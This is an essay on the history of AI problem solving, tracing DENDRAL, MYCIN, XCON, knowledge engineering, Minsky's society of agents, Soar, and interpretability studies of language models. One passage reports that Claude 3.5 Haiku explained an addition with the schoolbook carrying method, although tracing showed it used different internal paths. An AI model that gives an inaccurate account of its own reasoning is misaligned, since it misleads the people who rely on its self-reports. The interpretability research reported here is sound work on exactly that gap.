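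Feigenbaum's main argument was that people, the best general problem solvers we know of, are weak and shallow outside their own specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. This is a good reason to think that expert performance requires specific knowledge, but it doesn't show that general abilities matter little. The chess master could probably learn a fair amount of algebra with the same brain that learned chess.

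The principle is also hard to test because it defines knowledge so broadly. The standard statement, which Lindsay and colleagues quote, counts methods, representations and heuristics as knowledge, along with concepts and facts. On that definition, GPS's table of connections is knowledge, and so is Hao Wang's procedure for proving theorems, so it is hard to imagine a successful program that would count against the principle. A better test would keep the facts the same and change only what the program does with them. The DENDRAL team ran something close to this test without intending to.

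### How DENDRAL's specialists worked

DENDRAL began in 1965, when Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem for studying how people form hypotheses. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectra. He was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars with a mass spectrometer, and wanted a way to identify compounds that no library on Earth contained. Lindsay and colleagues recall that Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, looked at an early version and saw "how stupid the program was". The team then asked what knowledge he had that the program lacked.

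A mass spectrometer breaks a sample's molecules into fragments by firing electrons at them, and records how many fragments there are of each mass. The chemist then has to find a molecule that would produce those fragments. DENDRAL's generator proposed structures and its predictor tested them, but for most compounds there were too many structures to check. So the team added a planner, which examined the spectrum before the generator started and restricted which structures the generator could propose.

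The planner's rules are specific to families of compounds. In a ketone, for example, a carbon atom with an oxygen attached joins two chains, and this group has a mass of 28. If the chains have masses of 29 and 43, the whole molecule has a mass of 100. It tends to break on either side of the group, so the fragments that keep the group have masses of 57 and 71. These add up to 128, 28 more than the whole molecule, because both include the group. The planner therefore looks for two peaks whose masses add up to the molecule's plus 28. It also checks for high peaks 28 below each of them, left by fragments that have lost the group.

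When the planner finds this pattern, it can identify the molecule as a ketone and calculate the masses of its two chains. The generator then treats the carbon and oxygen as a single unit and builds only chains of those masses. Here one chain must have two carbons and the other three, so very few structures are left. Feigenbaum and colleagues reported that for this compound, 3-hexanone, DENDRAL generated only one of the 91 plausible structures, the correct one.

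Amines, which contain nitrogen, were harder, because nitrogen can join three chains and there are many more possible structures. The ketone approach was not nearly good enough. The team drew up 31 possible arrangements around the nitrogen, each with its own tests against the spectrum. They also added rules for a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which can show how many methyl groups a molecule has. A methyl group is a carbon atom with three hydrogens. These are four of the results:

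| Amine | Possible structures | Left after the mass-spectrum rules | Left after adding the methyl count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di-n-pentyl (10 carbons) | 1,238 | 83 | 1 |
| Tri-n-pentyl (15 carbons) | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl (16 carbons) | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl (20 carbons) | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

In the last row, the rules for the mass spectrum eliminated more than nine in ten of the candidates but still left over a million. Data from the second instrument narrowed these down. This molecule has three methyl groups, two of them on the nitrogen. Every chain ends in a methyl group and every branch adds another end, so the one remaining methyl group means a single unbranched chain. Feigenbaum and colleagues noted that human experts with only the mass spectrum are in the same position as the program, or perhaps a worse one. So a large part of the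 improvement on amines came from an extra measurement, which the program needed only a little chemistry to interpret.

The tri-n-pentyl result is better evidence for the value of the rules, which reduced 124,906 candidates to 40 without a second instrument. The team's estimate that specialised rules made the program up to 30,000 times faster also concerns amines. The amine problems averaged about half a second each, so at that ratio the most general methods would have needed about four hours per problem.

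### The same chemistry in two places

The planner's rules came largely from chemistry the team had already given the predictor, in the form of a general theory of how molecules break up. The team had tried using that theory to check every partly built structure, but this failed. For the planner, they took the theory's strongest effects, worked out in advance what these implied for each family, and stored the results as simple tests. Feigenbaum and colleagues described this as a translation from "first principles" into "cookbook recipes".

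DENDRAL used much the same knowledge in two ways. The program was too slow to be useful when its generator used the knowledge at every step, but fast when its planner used it once at the start. If the reasoning method hardly mattered, as the strong form claims, the difference should have been small. A supporter of the strong form could reply that turning principles into recipes creates new knowledge, since the definition of knowledge includes representations. But this makes the strong form true by definition, so it no longer predicts which programs will work.

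As the families became more complicated, the team found it hard to write complete and accurate rules by hand, so they built another program, the Planning Rule Generator, to derive each family's rules from the theory of mass spectrometry. It produced the rules for amines, alcohols, ethers and two kinds of sulfur compound. A fairly general program could thus produce specialized rules, although people had supplied the theory it relied on.

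The 1971 paper ended by proposing a combination of two approaches to building a general problem solver. One, taken by GPS and McCarthy's advice taker, is to look for universal methods and a universal way to describe problems. The opposite approach, known informally as the *big switch hypothesis*, is to collect many specialists and switch between them. DENDRAL had a switch with a specialist for each family, but all of them wrote their conclusions in a notation that the general generator could use. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought that the most important position on the switch might be the default, which passed any unfamiliar compound to the general methods.

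DENDRAL sometimes had to choose a specialist by trial and error. It guessed which kind of atom was the key one, called the matching specialist, and tried another guess if none of that specialist's arrangements fitted the data. Feigenbaum and colleagues left for another paper the larger question of how a program chooses the right specialist. The question is minor with a handful of chemical families, but a program meant to handle any task might need thousands of specialists, and choosing among them would itself be a search.

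DENDRAL's performance depended heavily on the family of compounds. Feigenbaum and colleagues called it an expert for some families and "a novice, or worse" for the others, which meant most of chemistry. In a small early comparison, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, gave the same few problems to the program, some graduate students and a postdoctoral chemist. The program solved one problem that the postdoctoral chemist got wrong, and the postdoctoral chemist solved another that the program got wrong. The program took two to five minutes per problem, and the chemists took 15 to 40. Specialists whom the team admitted were sympathetic thought that the program did as well as the students and the postdoctoral chemist within its narrow task.

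By 1977 DENDRAL had a new structure generator that used little specialised knowledge but did better than people. It could handle molecules with rings, and it listed every structure that satisfied a chemist's conditions. Feigenbaum wrote that no human could rival it. Its algorithm was mathematically proved to miss and repeat nothing, so DENDRAL was hardly a "methods-poor" program. Lindsay and colleagues later conceded that DENDRAL's success, at a time when the search for general systems was failing, did not settle which approach was better.

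### MYCIN and the blind test

MYCIN, which grew out of Edward Shortliffe's doctoral work at Stanford in the mid-1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. A typical rule, slightly simplified, is that if a rod-shaped bacterium from the blood does not hold a certain stain, and the patient has weakened defences, the bacterium may well be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert who supplied the rule also rated its certainty, here 0.6, and the program combined these ratings by a formula that Feigenbaum called ad hoc but simple.

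MYCIN used an old reasoning method. It started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would establish it, and then tried to establish their conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor. The Logic Theorist had worked backwards from theorems in much the same way in 1956. MYCIN differed in its rules, which contained medical judgment instead of a few axioms of logic.

In a preliminary evaluation, most experts on a panel judged MYCIN's decisions to be as good as their own in 90% of the cases. But the judges in such studies knew which advice came from the computer, and they disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) mentions both as reasons an earlier study of blood infections was hard to interpret.

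For the next test, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, collected treatments for ten cases of meningitis from MYCIN and nine human prescribers. Eight meningitis specialists from outside Stanford judged the treatments without knowing who had chosen them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty.

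Each prescriber received 80 judgments, eight for each of the ten cases, so MYCIN beat the best of the five by 52 acceptable judgments to 50. The difference is far too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the result is good evidence that it was about as good as the specialists on cases like these. The scores also show how little the experts agreed, since the judges found even the best human choices unacceptable more than a third of the time. The test doesn't show how much of MYCIN's performance came from its rules and how much from its reasoning, because it didn't compare different reasoning methods using the same rules.

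A program called PUFF provides better evidence on that question. Feigenbaum's group took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections, and added 55 rules for diagnosing lung disease from breathing tests. They used 100 cases to work out the rules and 150 others to test them. PUFF agreed with the expert's diagnosis in about 90% to 100% of the test cases, depending on the disease and whether the severity had to match exactly. The unchanged method worked in a second area of medicine, which supports the view that a simple method can achieve a lot.

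PUFF also resembles GPS. PUFF's makers separated a general method from the description of a subject and then replaced the description, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had done when they moved from logic to trigonometry. But most of the work now went into the description, which had only fifty-five rules, none of them available in a medical textbook.

### Ordering a computer

The best-known commercial program of this kind was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who mocked GPS's name) wrote around 1980 for Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. Digital's customers could combine processors, memory, disks, cabinets and cables in a huge number of ways, and their orders often left out necessary parts. R1 checked an order, added whatever was missing, and worked out where everything went.

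XCON did the job in stages, in a fixed order. In each stage, it looked for rules that matched the machine as configured so far and added the next component. McDermott knew enough about the task to make nearly every step correct, so XCON rarely had to go back. It is therefore the strongest case for the idea that knowledge can replace search. But the rules described Digital's products, which kept changing, so Digital needed people to maintain them. XCON started with several hundred rules and grew to several thousand during the 1980s. By then, enough businesses used such systems for Feigenbaum (1988) to write a book about them, *The Rise of the Expert Company*.

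### Getting the rules out of the experts

The people who built these programs became known as *knowledge engineers*, and their main difficulty was finding out what the experts knew. Buchanan and colleagues called this one of the biggest bottlenecks in developing DENDRAL. They published a condensed dialogue, based on real sessions of one or two hours, in which a chemist and a programmer discuss the rules for ketones.

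The conversation starts when the programmer asks what exactly a ketone is. The chemist mentions three ways ketones break up, and the programmer needs each one explained. One is a rearrangement in which a hydrogen atom moves from one part of the molecule to another. The chemist draws it, and the programmer asks him to go through it step by step. The chemist answers that nobody can really say what the sequence of events is, only what goes in and what comes out. The programmer leaves with a sheet of cryptic notes and a plan to program the rules wrongly, since the chemist will find it easier to correct specific errors than to explain everything at once.

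In the second session, the program predicts peaks that shouldn't be there. After a long time, the chemist and the programmer trace the errors to something the programmer misunderstood. Meanwhile, the chemist has remembered two things he forgot to mention in the first session.

Buchanan and colleagues thought that communication was only part of the problem. The theory of mass spectrometry was a collection of principles and exceptions, like the theory of good chess play, and nobody had written it down in full. Feigenbaum later added that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that such knowledge tends to emerge only when the expert works on many specific problems.

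The team found several ways to reduce the work. They moved the chemical rules out of the program code and into tables, so that a chemist and a programmer could try many changes in one session. Building PUFF, which reused MYCIN's reasoning program, took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. Randall Davis, another Stanford doctoral student, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to help experts correct MYCIN directly. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led him back through MYCIN's reasoning to the step he thought was wrong, so he could change or add a rule.

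Another program, Meta-DENDRAL, found rules without an expert stating them. Given molecules of known structure and their spectra, it searched for rules that explained how the molecules had broken up. It started from the most general rule possible, that anything can break anywhere, and made it more specific as long as the evidence supported this. It found rules for one group of compounds with rings whose theory chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged these rules excellent, and the team published them in a chemistry journal. But people had chosen the chemical terms its rules could use, so Meta-DENDRAL, like GPS, needed a good description of its task.

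### Had the field changed its mind?

In 1977, Goldstein and Papert of MIT wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that AI had begun with the hope that a few simple but powerful techniques would be enough to make programs intelligent. They said there had since been "a shift in paradigm", and that the fundamental problem was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it. As evidence, they cited a decade of experience with uniform methods, which they described as hopelessly inefficient on complex problems.

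Language was their main example. In "John tickled the girl with the feather", the feather may be what John used or something the girl had. In "John tickled the girl with the funny nose", a five-year-old would know that the nose belongs to the girl. Both sentences have the same grammatical form, so a program that works only with grammar cannot tell which reading is right. It needs to know that feathers are good for tickling and noses are not. GPS could parse sentences, but it did so by searching through grammatical structures.

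Goldstein and Papert also pointed to the integration of formulas, another of the tasks GPS had worked on. An early program searched for a way to combine basic formulas. Later ones, based on a 1967 design by Joel Moses, analyzed the problem more deeply and needed no search to find an integral. Goldstein and Papert expected programs that understand language to develop in the same direction, and thought that most of them would soon no longer need to backtrack. They admitted that such trends can go too far.

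Newell argued in 1983 that the field had broadened rather than changed paradigm. He agreed that it had started to study systems with a lot of specific knowledge. But in his account heuristic search "invariably continued to show up in these programs", and where it did not, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. He thought the dispute was moot by 1980.

Newell's facts are hard to dispute, because Feigenbaum reported the same thing. Feigenbaum called generate-and-test "omnipresent" in his group's programs and said they used it because it was useful, not because of any doctrine. DENDRAL, MYCIN and Meta-DENDRAL all searched. XCON and the later integration programs mostly did not, which fits Newell's exception for easy problems. But most people cannot solve these problems, and they became easy only after somebody had analysed the task thoroughly, as Wang had done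 with propositional logic.

Newell also distinguished search through a problem space from search through a program's memory for knowledge relevant to the current step. The number of possibilities in a problem space grows very rapidly, but people can organize a memory in advance so that a program can search it quickly. A system like XCON searched little through a problem space but a great deal through its memory, because at every step it had to find the few rules that applied among thousands.

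Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, took a position compatible with Newell's. They described a continuum from already knowing an answer to searching for it, with analogy, generalization and observation in between. On this view, knowledge is often the stored result of an earlier search. Searching takes much more effort than storing the result, so it makes sense to search once and remember. Their example was that everybody knows about electricity, but few people have flown kites in thunderstorms. They still maintained that only a small part of knowledge applies across domains without losing most of its power.

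If that is right, the general-methods claim fails at its third step for expert tasks. The knowledge a program needs about chemistry, infections or Digital's cabinets doesn't fit in a short description, and extending the program to another subject means collecting new knowledge. The second step holds up better, since the same simple methods worked in one subject after another. Experts also had to acquire their knowledge somehow, and the first item on Goldstein and Papert's list of unanswered questions was how a system that relies on so much stored knowledge would acquire it.

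### Outside the domain

Expert systems failed abruptly on problems outside their rules. DENDRAL at least had general methods to fall back on, but most of the others had none and could not detect when a problem was outside their rules. In 1984, McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, which would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would be dead from loss of fluid. MYCIN had rules about which drugs kill which bacteria but none about what happens to a patient over time, which its designers relied on doctors to know.

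McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need a stock of ordinary facts. Expert systems could manage without one because their users supplied this knowledge. In this respect MYCIN depended on people as much as GPS did. Doctors had to recognize an infection, decide whether MYCIN was the right program to consult, order the tests, and notice when its advice made no sense so that they could ignore it.

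People in an unfamiliar situation fall back on broader knowledge, and then on common sense. Lenat concluded that programs could do the same if somebody gave them that knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write it down by hand.

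## One architecture or many mechanisms

Cyc was an attempt to give a program much more knowledge, but it left open how to organize a program to use that knowledge. Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell had both worked on this question since the 1950s and reached nearly opposite answers. Minsky thought a mind was a large collection of different methods, with other parts to manage them. Newell thought one fixed structure with a few mechanisms would be enough if it could learn. He was trying to repair the faults he had found in GPS, while Minsky was arguing against programs of that kind.

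### Minsky's society of agents

In 1961 Minsky had doubted that any one simple mechanism would be enough. His later view grew largely out of building a robot. In the late 1960s he, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT connected cameras, a mechanical hand and a computer, and programmed them to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) quotes Minsky's recollection that no single method of seeing worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. The team ended up with hundreds of small programs for seeing, grasping and moving things. A planner working on Sussman's three blocks is told at the start that C is on A, but the robot had to work out such facts from a picture.

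In MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see*, Minsky says that perhaps the central problem was to get computers to handle "mixtures of different kinds of information". By 1974 he and Papert were criticizing what they called the power strategy. In a passage quoted by Goldstein and Papert, Minsky and Papert describe it as the search for a general increase in computational power, for example through parallel computers or better versions of resolution.

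Minsky and Seymour Papert tried to write a book about their alternative but gave up because the ideas were not ready. Minsky published *The Society of Mind* alone in 1986. He used the word *agent* for any mental process simple enough to understand, and argued that intelligence comes from large numbers of agents that are not intelligent themselves. In his theory, some agents do the work, and others supervise or suppress it. For memory, *K-lines* record the agents that were active when the mind solved a problem and can reactivate them when a similar problem comes up.

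GPS's method reappears in the book as one kind of agent, the *difference-engine*. It uses means-ends analysis, but with a subagent for each kind of difference instead of a table of connections. Means-ends analysis controlled the whole GPS program, but in a society of agents it is only one way of pursuing a goal, and other agents can interrupt it.

### The argument for many methods

Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, makes the argument for many mechanisms most directly. Every method and every way of representing knowledge works for some problems and fails for others, and none covers everything that people do. A mind that relied on just one would have nothing to fall back on when it failed, so a mind needs several, along with managers that detect when one is stuck and switch to another.

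One of his examples from logic uses three statements about A, B, C and D, that at least one is true, that at least two are true, and that at least three are true. Written out with "and" and "or", the first is a list of four letters, the second a list of six pairs and the third a list of four triples. A program that compares symbols would find little resemblance between them. They are obviously similar when written as S(1), S(2) and S(3), where the number is the minimum that must be true. GPS chose its steps by looking for differences, so it would have treated the three statements as very different in the first notation and similar in the second.

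Similarity also depends on the goal. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good to sit in but may differ greatly in weight, which matters to someone carrying them upstairs. This matters for means-ends analysis because someone has to list the differences that count. Minsky thought a problem solver should classify things partly by their uses, and that the knowledge this takes cannot be obtained by examining the things alone.

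The claim that general problem solving needs many methods is well supported. Hao Wang's rules beat the Logic Theorist but could not solve a river puzzle, and MYCIN had knowledge of bacteria but not of patients. The inference that many mechanisms must therefore be built is weaker, because a program with one simple learning procedure might acquire the methods and also learn when to use each.

Minsky granted that one huge network could in principle learn everything by itself, since evolution produced the human brain through a single great search. But he thought anyone encouraged by this was ignoring the scale of that search, which took a billion years and an enormous number of lives. His argument depends on how much search is needed, so it could turn out wrong if someone found a much more efficient search, or had much more computing power and a rich source of examples to learn from.

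In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky said more about the managers, which he called critics and selectors. A critic recognizes a type of difficulty, and a selector then switches on a way of thinking that suits it. The ways of thinking include looking for an analogy when a problem seems familiar, describing the problem differently when it doesn't, and splitting it up if it is still too hard. *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter for the book, attributes the narrowness of existing programs mostly to the way people program them, since programmers usually give a program only the knowledge they expect it to need for each problem.

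Each critic-selector pair is a rule of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". Newell had been building programs from such rules since the 1960s.

### Out of the pit

Newell started from a fault in GPS. Once the program began working on a subgoal, it tended to keep setting up further subgoals below it. Simon describes it as burrowing into a deep pit with no way for the top levels to regain control. Newell and Simon had also noticed that people doing puzzles often took steps unrelated to any difference from the goal. One of their puzzles was to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. The last column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. The next column is L + L plus that 1, so R must be odd. People work this out by applying a piece of knowledge when it becomes useful, not by comparing the present situation with the finished sum.

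They therefore wanted small, independent pieces of knowledge that could apply whenever their conditions held. *Production systems* work this way. The program's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules, all of which are checked against a shared *working memory* that describes the present situation. A rule about the top-level goal can interrupt at any time, however deep the program has gone. Newell had already described something similar in 1962, a set of workers looking at one blackboard, each of whom adds to it when he has something useful to add. That is close to a society, although the same year he also wrote that a problem solver should be "a single personality", wandering over its goals like an explorer.

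The first attempt to build a very large production system failed. Newell and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon decided in 1976 that nobody could write so many rules by hand and that the program should instead learn them from people's instructions. None of the systems they built could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell called the project "a first-class failure", although John McDermott, who worked on it, went on to write R1, Digital's configuration program. Laird and Rosenbloom were students on the project, and they started its successor, Soar, with Newell in the early 1980s.

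### How Soar works

*Soar* is a *cognitive architecture*, a fixed set of mechanisms that stays the same while the knowledge it works with changes. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *Soar*, wanted it to handle everything from routine tasks to very hard open-ended ones. Like GPS, it treats every task as a search through a problem space. For each step, it does the following:

1. All the rules that match working memory fire, and keep firing until nothing new happens. Some of them add facts, and others add preferences, such as "this move is better than that one".
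2. A fixed procedure looks at the preferences and makes a decision, for example which operator to apply.
3. If the preferences do not settle the matter, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It automatically sets up a subgoal to settle it, and works on the subgoal by the same steps.
4. When it has settled the impasse, Soar stores the result as a new rule. The conditions of this rule are the facts from before the impasse that the work on the subgoal relied on.

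Newell's group called the last step *chunking*. GPS had only three kinds of goal, but Soar can create a subgoal for any decision it cannot make, including how to carry out an operator it has already chosen.

One of its standard tasks was the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three tray and the player slides them one at a time into the gap. Suppose this is the position:

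```
Present      Goal
1 2 3        1 2 3
8 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

The three possible moves are 6 down, 7 right and 5 left. If no rule prefers any of them, Soar reaches an impasse. In the subgoal it simulates each move and scores the result. If a move earns 1 point for putting a tile in its proper place and loses 1 for taking a tile out of it, the 6 scores 1 and the others score minus 1, so Soar moves the 6. Soar also learns a new rule that a move scores 1 if it puts a tile in its place. The rule applies to other tiles and positions because the score depended only on the tile that moved. Next time, Soar can score such a move without trying it first.

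In this example Soar does hill climbing without a hill-climbing program. The behaviour comes from its legal moves, a way of scoring them and an impasse. If Soar has instead chosen an operator that it cannot yet apply, the impasse gives it the subgoal of reaching a situation where it can, which is GPS's Apply goal. Laird and colleagues list more than a dozen weak methods that they obtained this way, including means-ends analysis and several that chess programs use. The methods on Newell's 1969 list thus became things that one mechanism does with different amounts of knowledge.

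Chunking is also a concrete example of Lenat and Feigenbaum's idea that knowledge is often the stored result of an earlier search. It has the same limit, because the new rules contain only what Soar could already have worked out. They make Soar faster but add no new knowledge about the world. A new rule may also be too general, and in 1987 Soar had no way to recover from learning a wrong one.

Chunks and K-lines both store the outcome of problem solving for later use. A K-line is supposed to bring back the state of mind in which the solution was found, including the memory of false starts. A chunk keeps only the conditions and the result, which may be why people could program it.

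### What Soar achieved

By 1987 Soar had worked on small versions of many of the tasks that had defined the field. They included the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, the monkey and the bananas, and water jugs, all of which GPS had solved. The group then took on the expert systems. R1-Soar covered about a quarter of what R1 could do, and R1 had about 3,300 rules by then. R1-Soar could work slowly from basic knowledge of the task, and chunking then turned the results into quick rules like those the knowledge engineers had written by hand.

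R1-Soar is good evidence that one architecture can do both puzzles and expert work, which the dispute over general methods and knowledge had seemed to rule out. Laird and colleagues said they could extend it to all of R1 if the effort were worthwhile, but they had not done so. Most of their other demonstrations were also small.

They also acknowledged that Soar could not acquire new tasks automatically or create new representations, and that it had little contact with the outside world. GPS had the same weaknesses. People still had to choose the problem space, although Gregg Yost later made this easier with a language for describing tasks at the level of states and operators. With it, he could build certain expert systems at least as fast as developers who had special tools for the subject.

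Soar did have uses outside the laboratory. R1-Soar led to RIME, Digital's new language for building expert systems. In 1997, TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a continuous 48-hour simulated exercise held by the US military. The program coordinated with people and accepted new orders in flight. Its developers had written several thousand rules based on what experts told them about flying missions, so its success owed at least as much to Feigenbaum's principle as to the architecture. Dispatcher-Soar, a message-handling program, was a better test of large-scale learning. It learned more than 10,000 rules without slowing down.

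Newell set out a larger ambition for Soar in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He had complained since 1973 that psychologists ran one experiment after another without fitting the results together. He wanted theories that covered memory, learning, problem solving, language and the rest with a single set of mechanisms, and offered Soar as an example rather than as the only candidate. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, a critical review, praised the research but found the theory poorly specified and concluded that it did not hold up under close testing against the evidence. The review's verdict applies to Soar as a psychological theory, not to how well the program solves problems.

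Simon and Newell, the two senior partners in GPS, came to disagree about how much one program should cover. Simon preferred separate programs that each imitated a significant range of human behaviour but were not meant to model the whole mind.

Soar's development since then partly answers the question of how many mechanisms are needed. In 1987 chunking was its only way of learning, and its designers expected to add most of the missing abilities without major changes. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists several new modules, which provide reinforcement learning (adjusting choices according to reward), separate memories for facts and for past experiences, and a system for spatial and visual information. Soar's developers had found that rules and chunking were not enough. This supports Minsky only to a degree, since a handful of modules is far fewer than the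 thousands of specialised systems he thought a brain contains.

### Could Minsky have been wrong?

Newell's view had the advantage that one could run it as a program. Few people have tried to implement much of *The Society of Mind*, which Singh attributes partly to Minsky's scattering the mechanisms through the book in fragments. Minsky had answered such complaints in the 1970s, when he wrote that the details of a theory would miss the point if machines that used it could not be made to think. That is reasonable advice for an early stage of research, but it leaves the theory hard to test. If a program with five methods fails, a supporter can always say that it needed fifty, or better managers. A supporter can also cite nearly any successful program as evidence, since nearly all of them have several parts.

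The 1990 essay is more exposed, because in it Minsky predicted what would go wrong with a particular kind of machine. These were *neural networks*, which consist of many simple units joined by connections, and learn by adjusting the strength of each connection. He objected to networks that were the same all the way through, with no division into specialised parts. He said that:

- one should not expect them to be generally able to parse the nested structure of sentences
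- a trained network can do only what it has learned, and giving it a different job generally means changing all its connections
- what it knows is locked up in the numbers, where other systems cannot get at it
- such networks should start to fail on problems of larger scale.

The large language models of the 2020s are a fair test of these predictions. They are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and most are stacks of nearly identical layers. They handle nested sentences and nested program code well, although not perfectly, and they switch from translation to arithmetic on request with no change to their connections. So the first two predictions did badly, at least for networks of this size. The third was right, and a field of research now tries to work out what the numbers inside these models represent.

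Minsky qualified the last prediction. He allowed that the networks might keep working if something pushed them toward simpler and more localized internal structure. He also wrote that the size at which they break down might be "quite large enough for our purposes", so the prediction rules out very little. His remark about memory has held up better. He thought that uniform networks could not handle nested structure without enough short-term memory, and that adding it might be an easy fix. Language models can use any part of the text in their input, which gives them a short-term memory of thousands of words. Arguably, he identified what uniform networks lacked but underestimated how much they could do with it.

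### Mechanisms inside trained networks

Researchers can now look for methods inside such a network instead of arguing about whether it should have them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, arrived at particular answers. For the sum 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the answer's approximate size and the other worked out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

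The model used quite different mechanisms for other questions. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represented Texas and then went from Texas to Austin. The researchers checked this by replacing the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. Another mechanism, active by default, made the model decline to answer questions about people, and a familiar name suppressed it. Minsky's society had agents that do much the same, which he called censors.

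Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), found even less unity within a single subject. They studied several language models and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than with one proper algorithm or memory alone. Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a result that falls within a certain range, and their many weak contributions add up to the answer.

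Minsky expected this variety, but nobody designed these parts. One training procedure produced all of them in one uniform architecture, which is closer to Newell's claim that different methods emerge when a fixed system has different knowledge. This doesn't vindicate Soar, whose rules and chunks are very different from how these networks learn. But it is a reason to doubt Minsky's inference from many methods to many built-in mechanisms, which was the weak step in his argument.

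The evidence has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues worked largely on a simplified copy of the model, and said their approach gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their tools also break the network's activity into separate features before anyone interprets it, so some of the separateness may come from the tools. The default refusal is a simple form of control, but neither study found a manager of the kind Minsky described, which notices when a method is stuck and brings in another. In the addition example, the network ran both paths every time and combined their results, so it did not choose between methods.

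## Learning: the part that was set aside

People gave GPS its methods, differences and operators, while the small mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku came from training on text. People can improve a program by hand, or it can improve by *learning*, which means changing in response to data or experience. When a doctor gave MYCIN a new rule, the program got better without learning, but Meta-DENDRAL learned its rules from spectra.

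Researchers disagree about what counts as learning. Simon proposed in 1983 that learning is any change that lets a system do better the next time it does the same task or one of the same kind. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, pointed out that a new razor blade improves the next shave, though nobody would call changing it learning. He also told his readers that he was born on a Tuesday. They learned this, but it would hardly help them do anything better. He preferred to call learning "the organization of experience", meaning that a system builds a record of its dealings with the world that it can use later, which excludes anything a designer puts in beforehand.

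Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* also distinguishes systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. Soar's chunking belongs mostly to the first group.

### The missing premise

None of the four steps in the argument behind GPS mentions learning. The fourth step is about people extending the program. But the descriptions could stay short only if GPS learned each subject's special rules by itself, and the argument had no premise about how a program would do that or how hard it would be.

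In a 1960 paper, "A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver", Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that GPS should find its own differences by treating the search for them as another problem to solve. The objects would be sets of differences, and the operators would change those sets. A set is plainly bad if it contains a difference that all of the original task's operators affect, or that none affect, because that difference cannot help GPS choose between them. So the program could inspect its own table of connections for such faults and try to remove them by means-ends analysis.

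This would have applied GPS's general methods to GPS itself, and success would have been strong evidence that a few such methods could suffice. But this kind of learning never became part of GPS's ordinary work, and people still supplied the differences for Ernst's eleven tasks.

Newell later explained why so few people in AI attempted such things. A researcher who wants a program to learn must first choose a space of possible programs for it to search. If the space is too large, learning becomes as hard as writing programs automatically, and if it is too small, the program learns little of interest. The researcher must then invent a way to search the space. Newell called this "a double task" with "a double risk".

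Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg (1971), in *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science*, admitted that they lacked the "insight, understanding, and daring" to have a program form theories when they began DENDRAL. They dared to start Meta-DENDRAL only after DENDRAL had given them a chemical vocabulary and working routines, so the problem space already existed.

### How the fields parted

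Newell began studying thinking in 1954 because of a program that learned to recognize letters. Within about ten years, research on such programs belonged to another field.

By Newell's account, the researchers who wanted to mechanize the mind still formed a single crowd in the early 1960s. They knew each other's work and went to the same conferences, but they disagreed about several things at once:

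| | AI | Pattern recognition and cybernetics |
|---|---|---|
| Described systems by | Symbols and programs | Continuous quantities, such as signal strengths |
| Typical task | Solving problems | Recognizing letters, speech or images |
| Took ideas from | Psychology | The nervous system |
| Wanted machines that | Perform | Learn |

A researcher could hold any mixture of these positions, and some did, but by 1965 the four disagreements had merged into one. People who thought in continuous quantities ended up in electrical engineering departments, and those who thought in programs ended up in computer science departments. At the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in London in 1971, the organizers decided to accept no more papers on pure pattern recognition. Newell thought this only confirmed what had already happened, but it closed the main AI conference to much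 of the work on learning.

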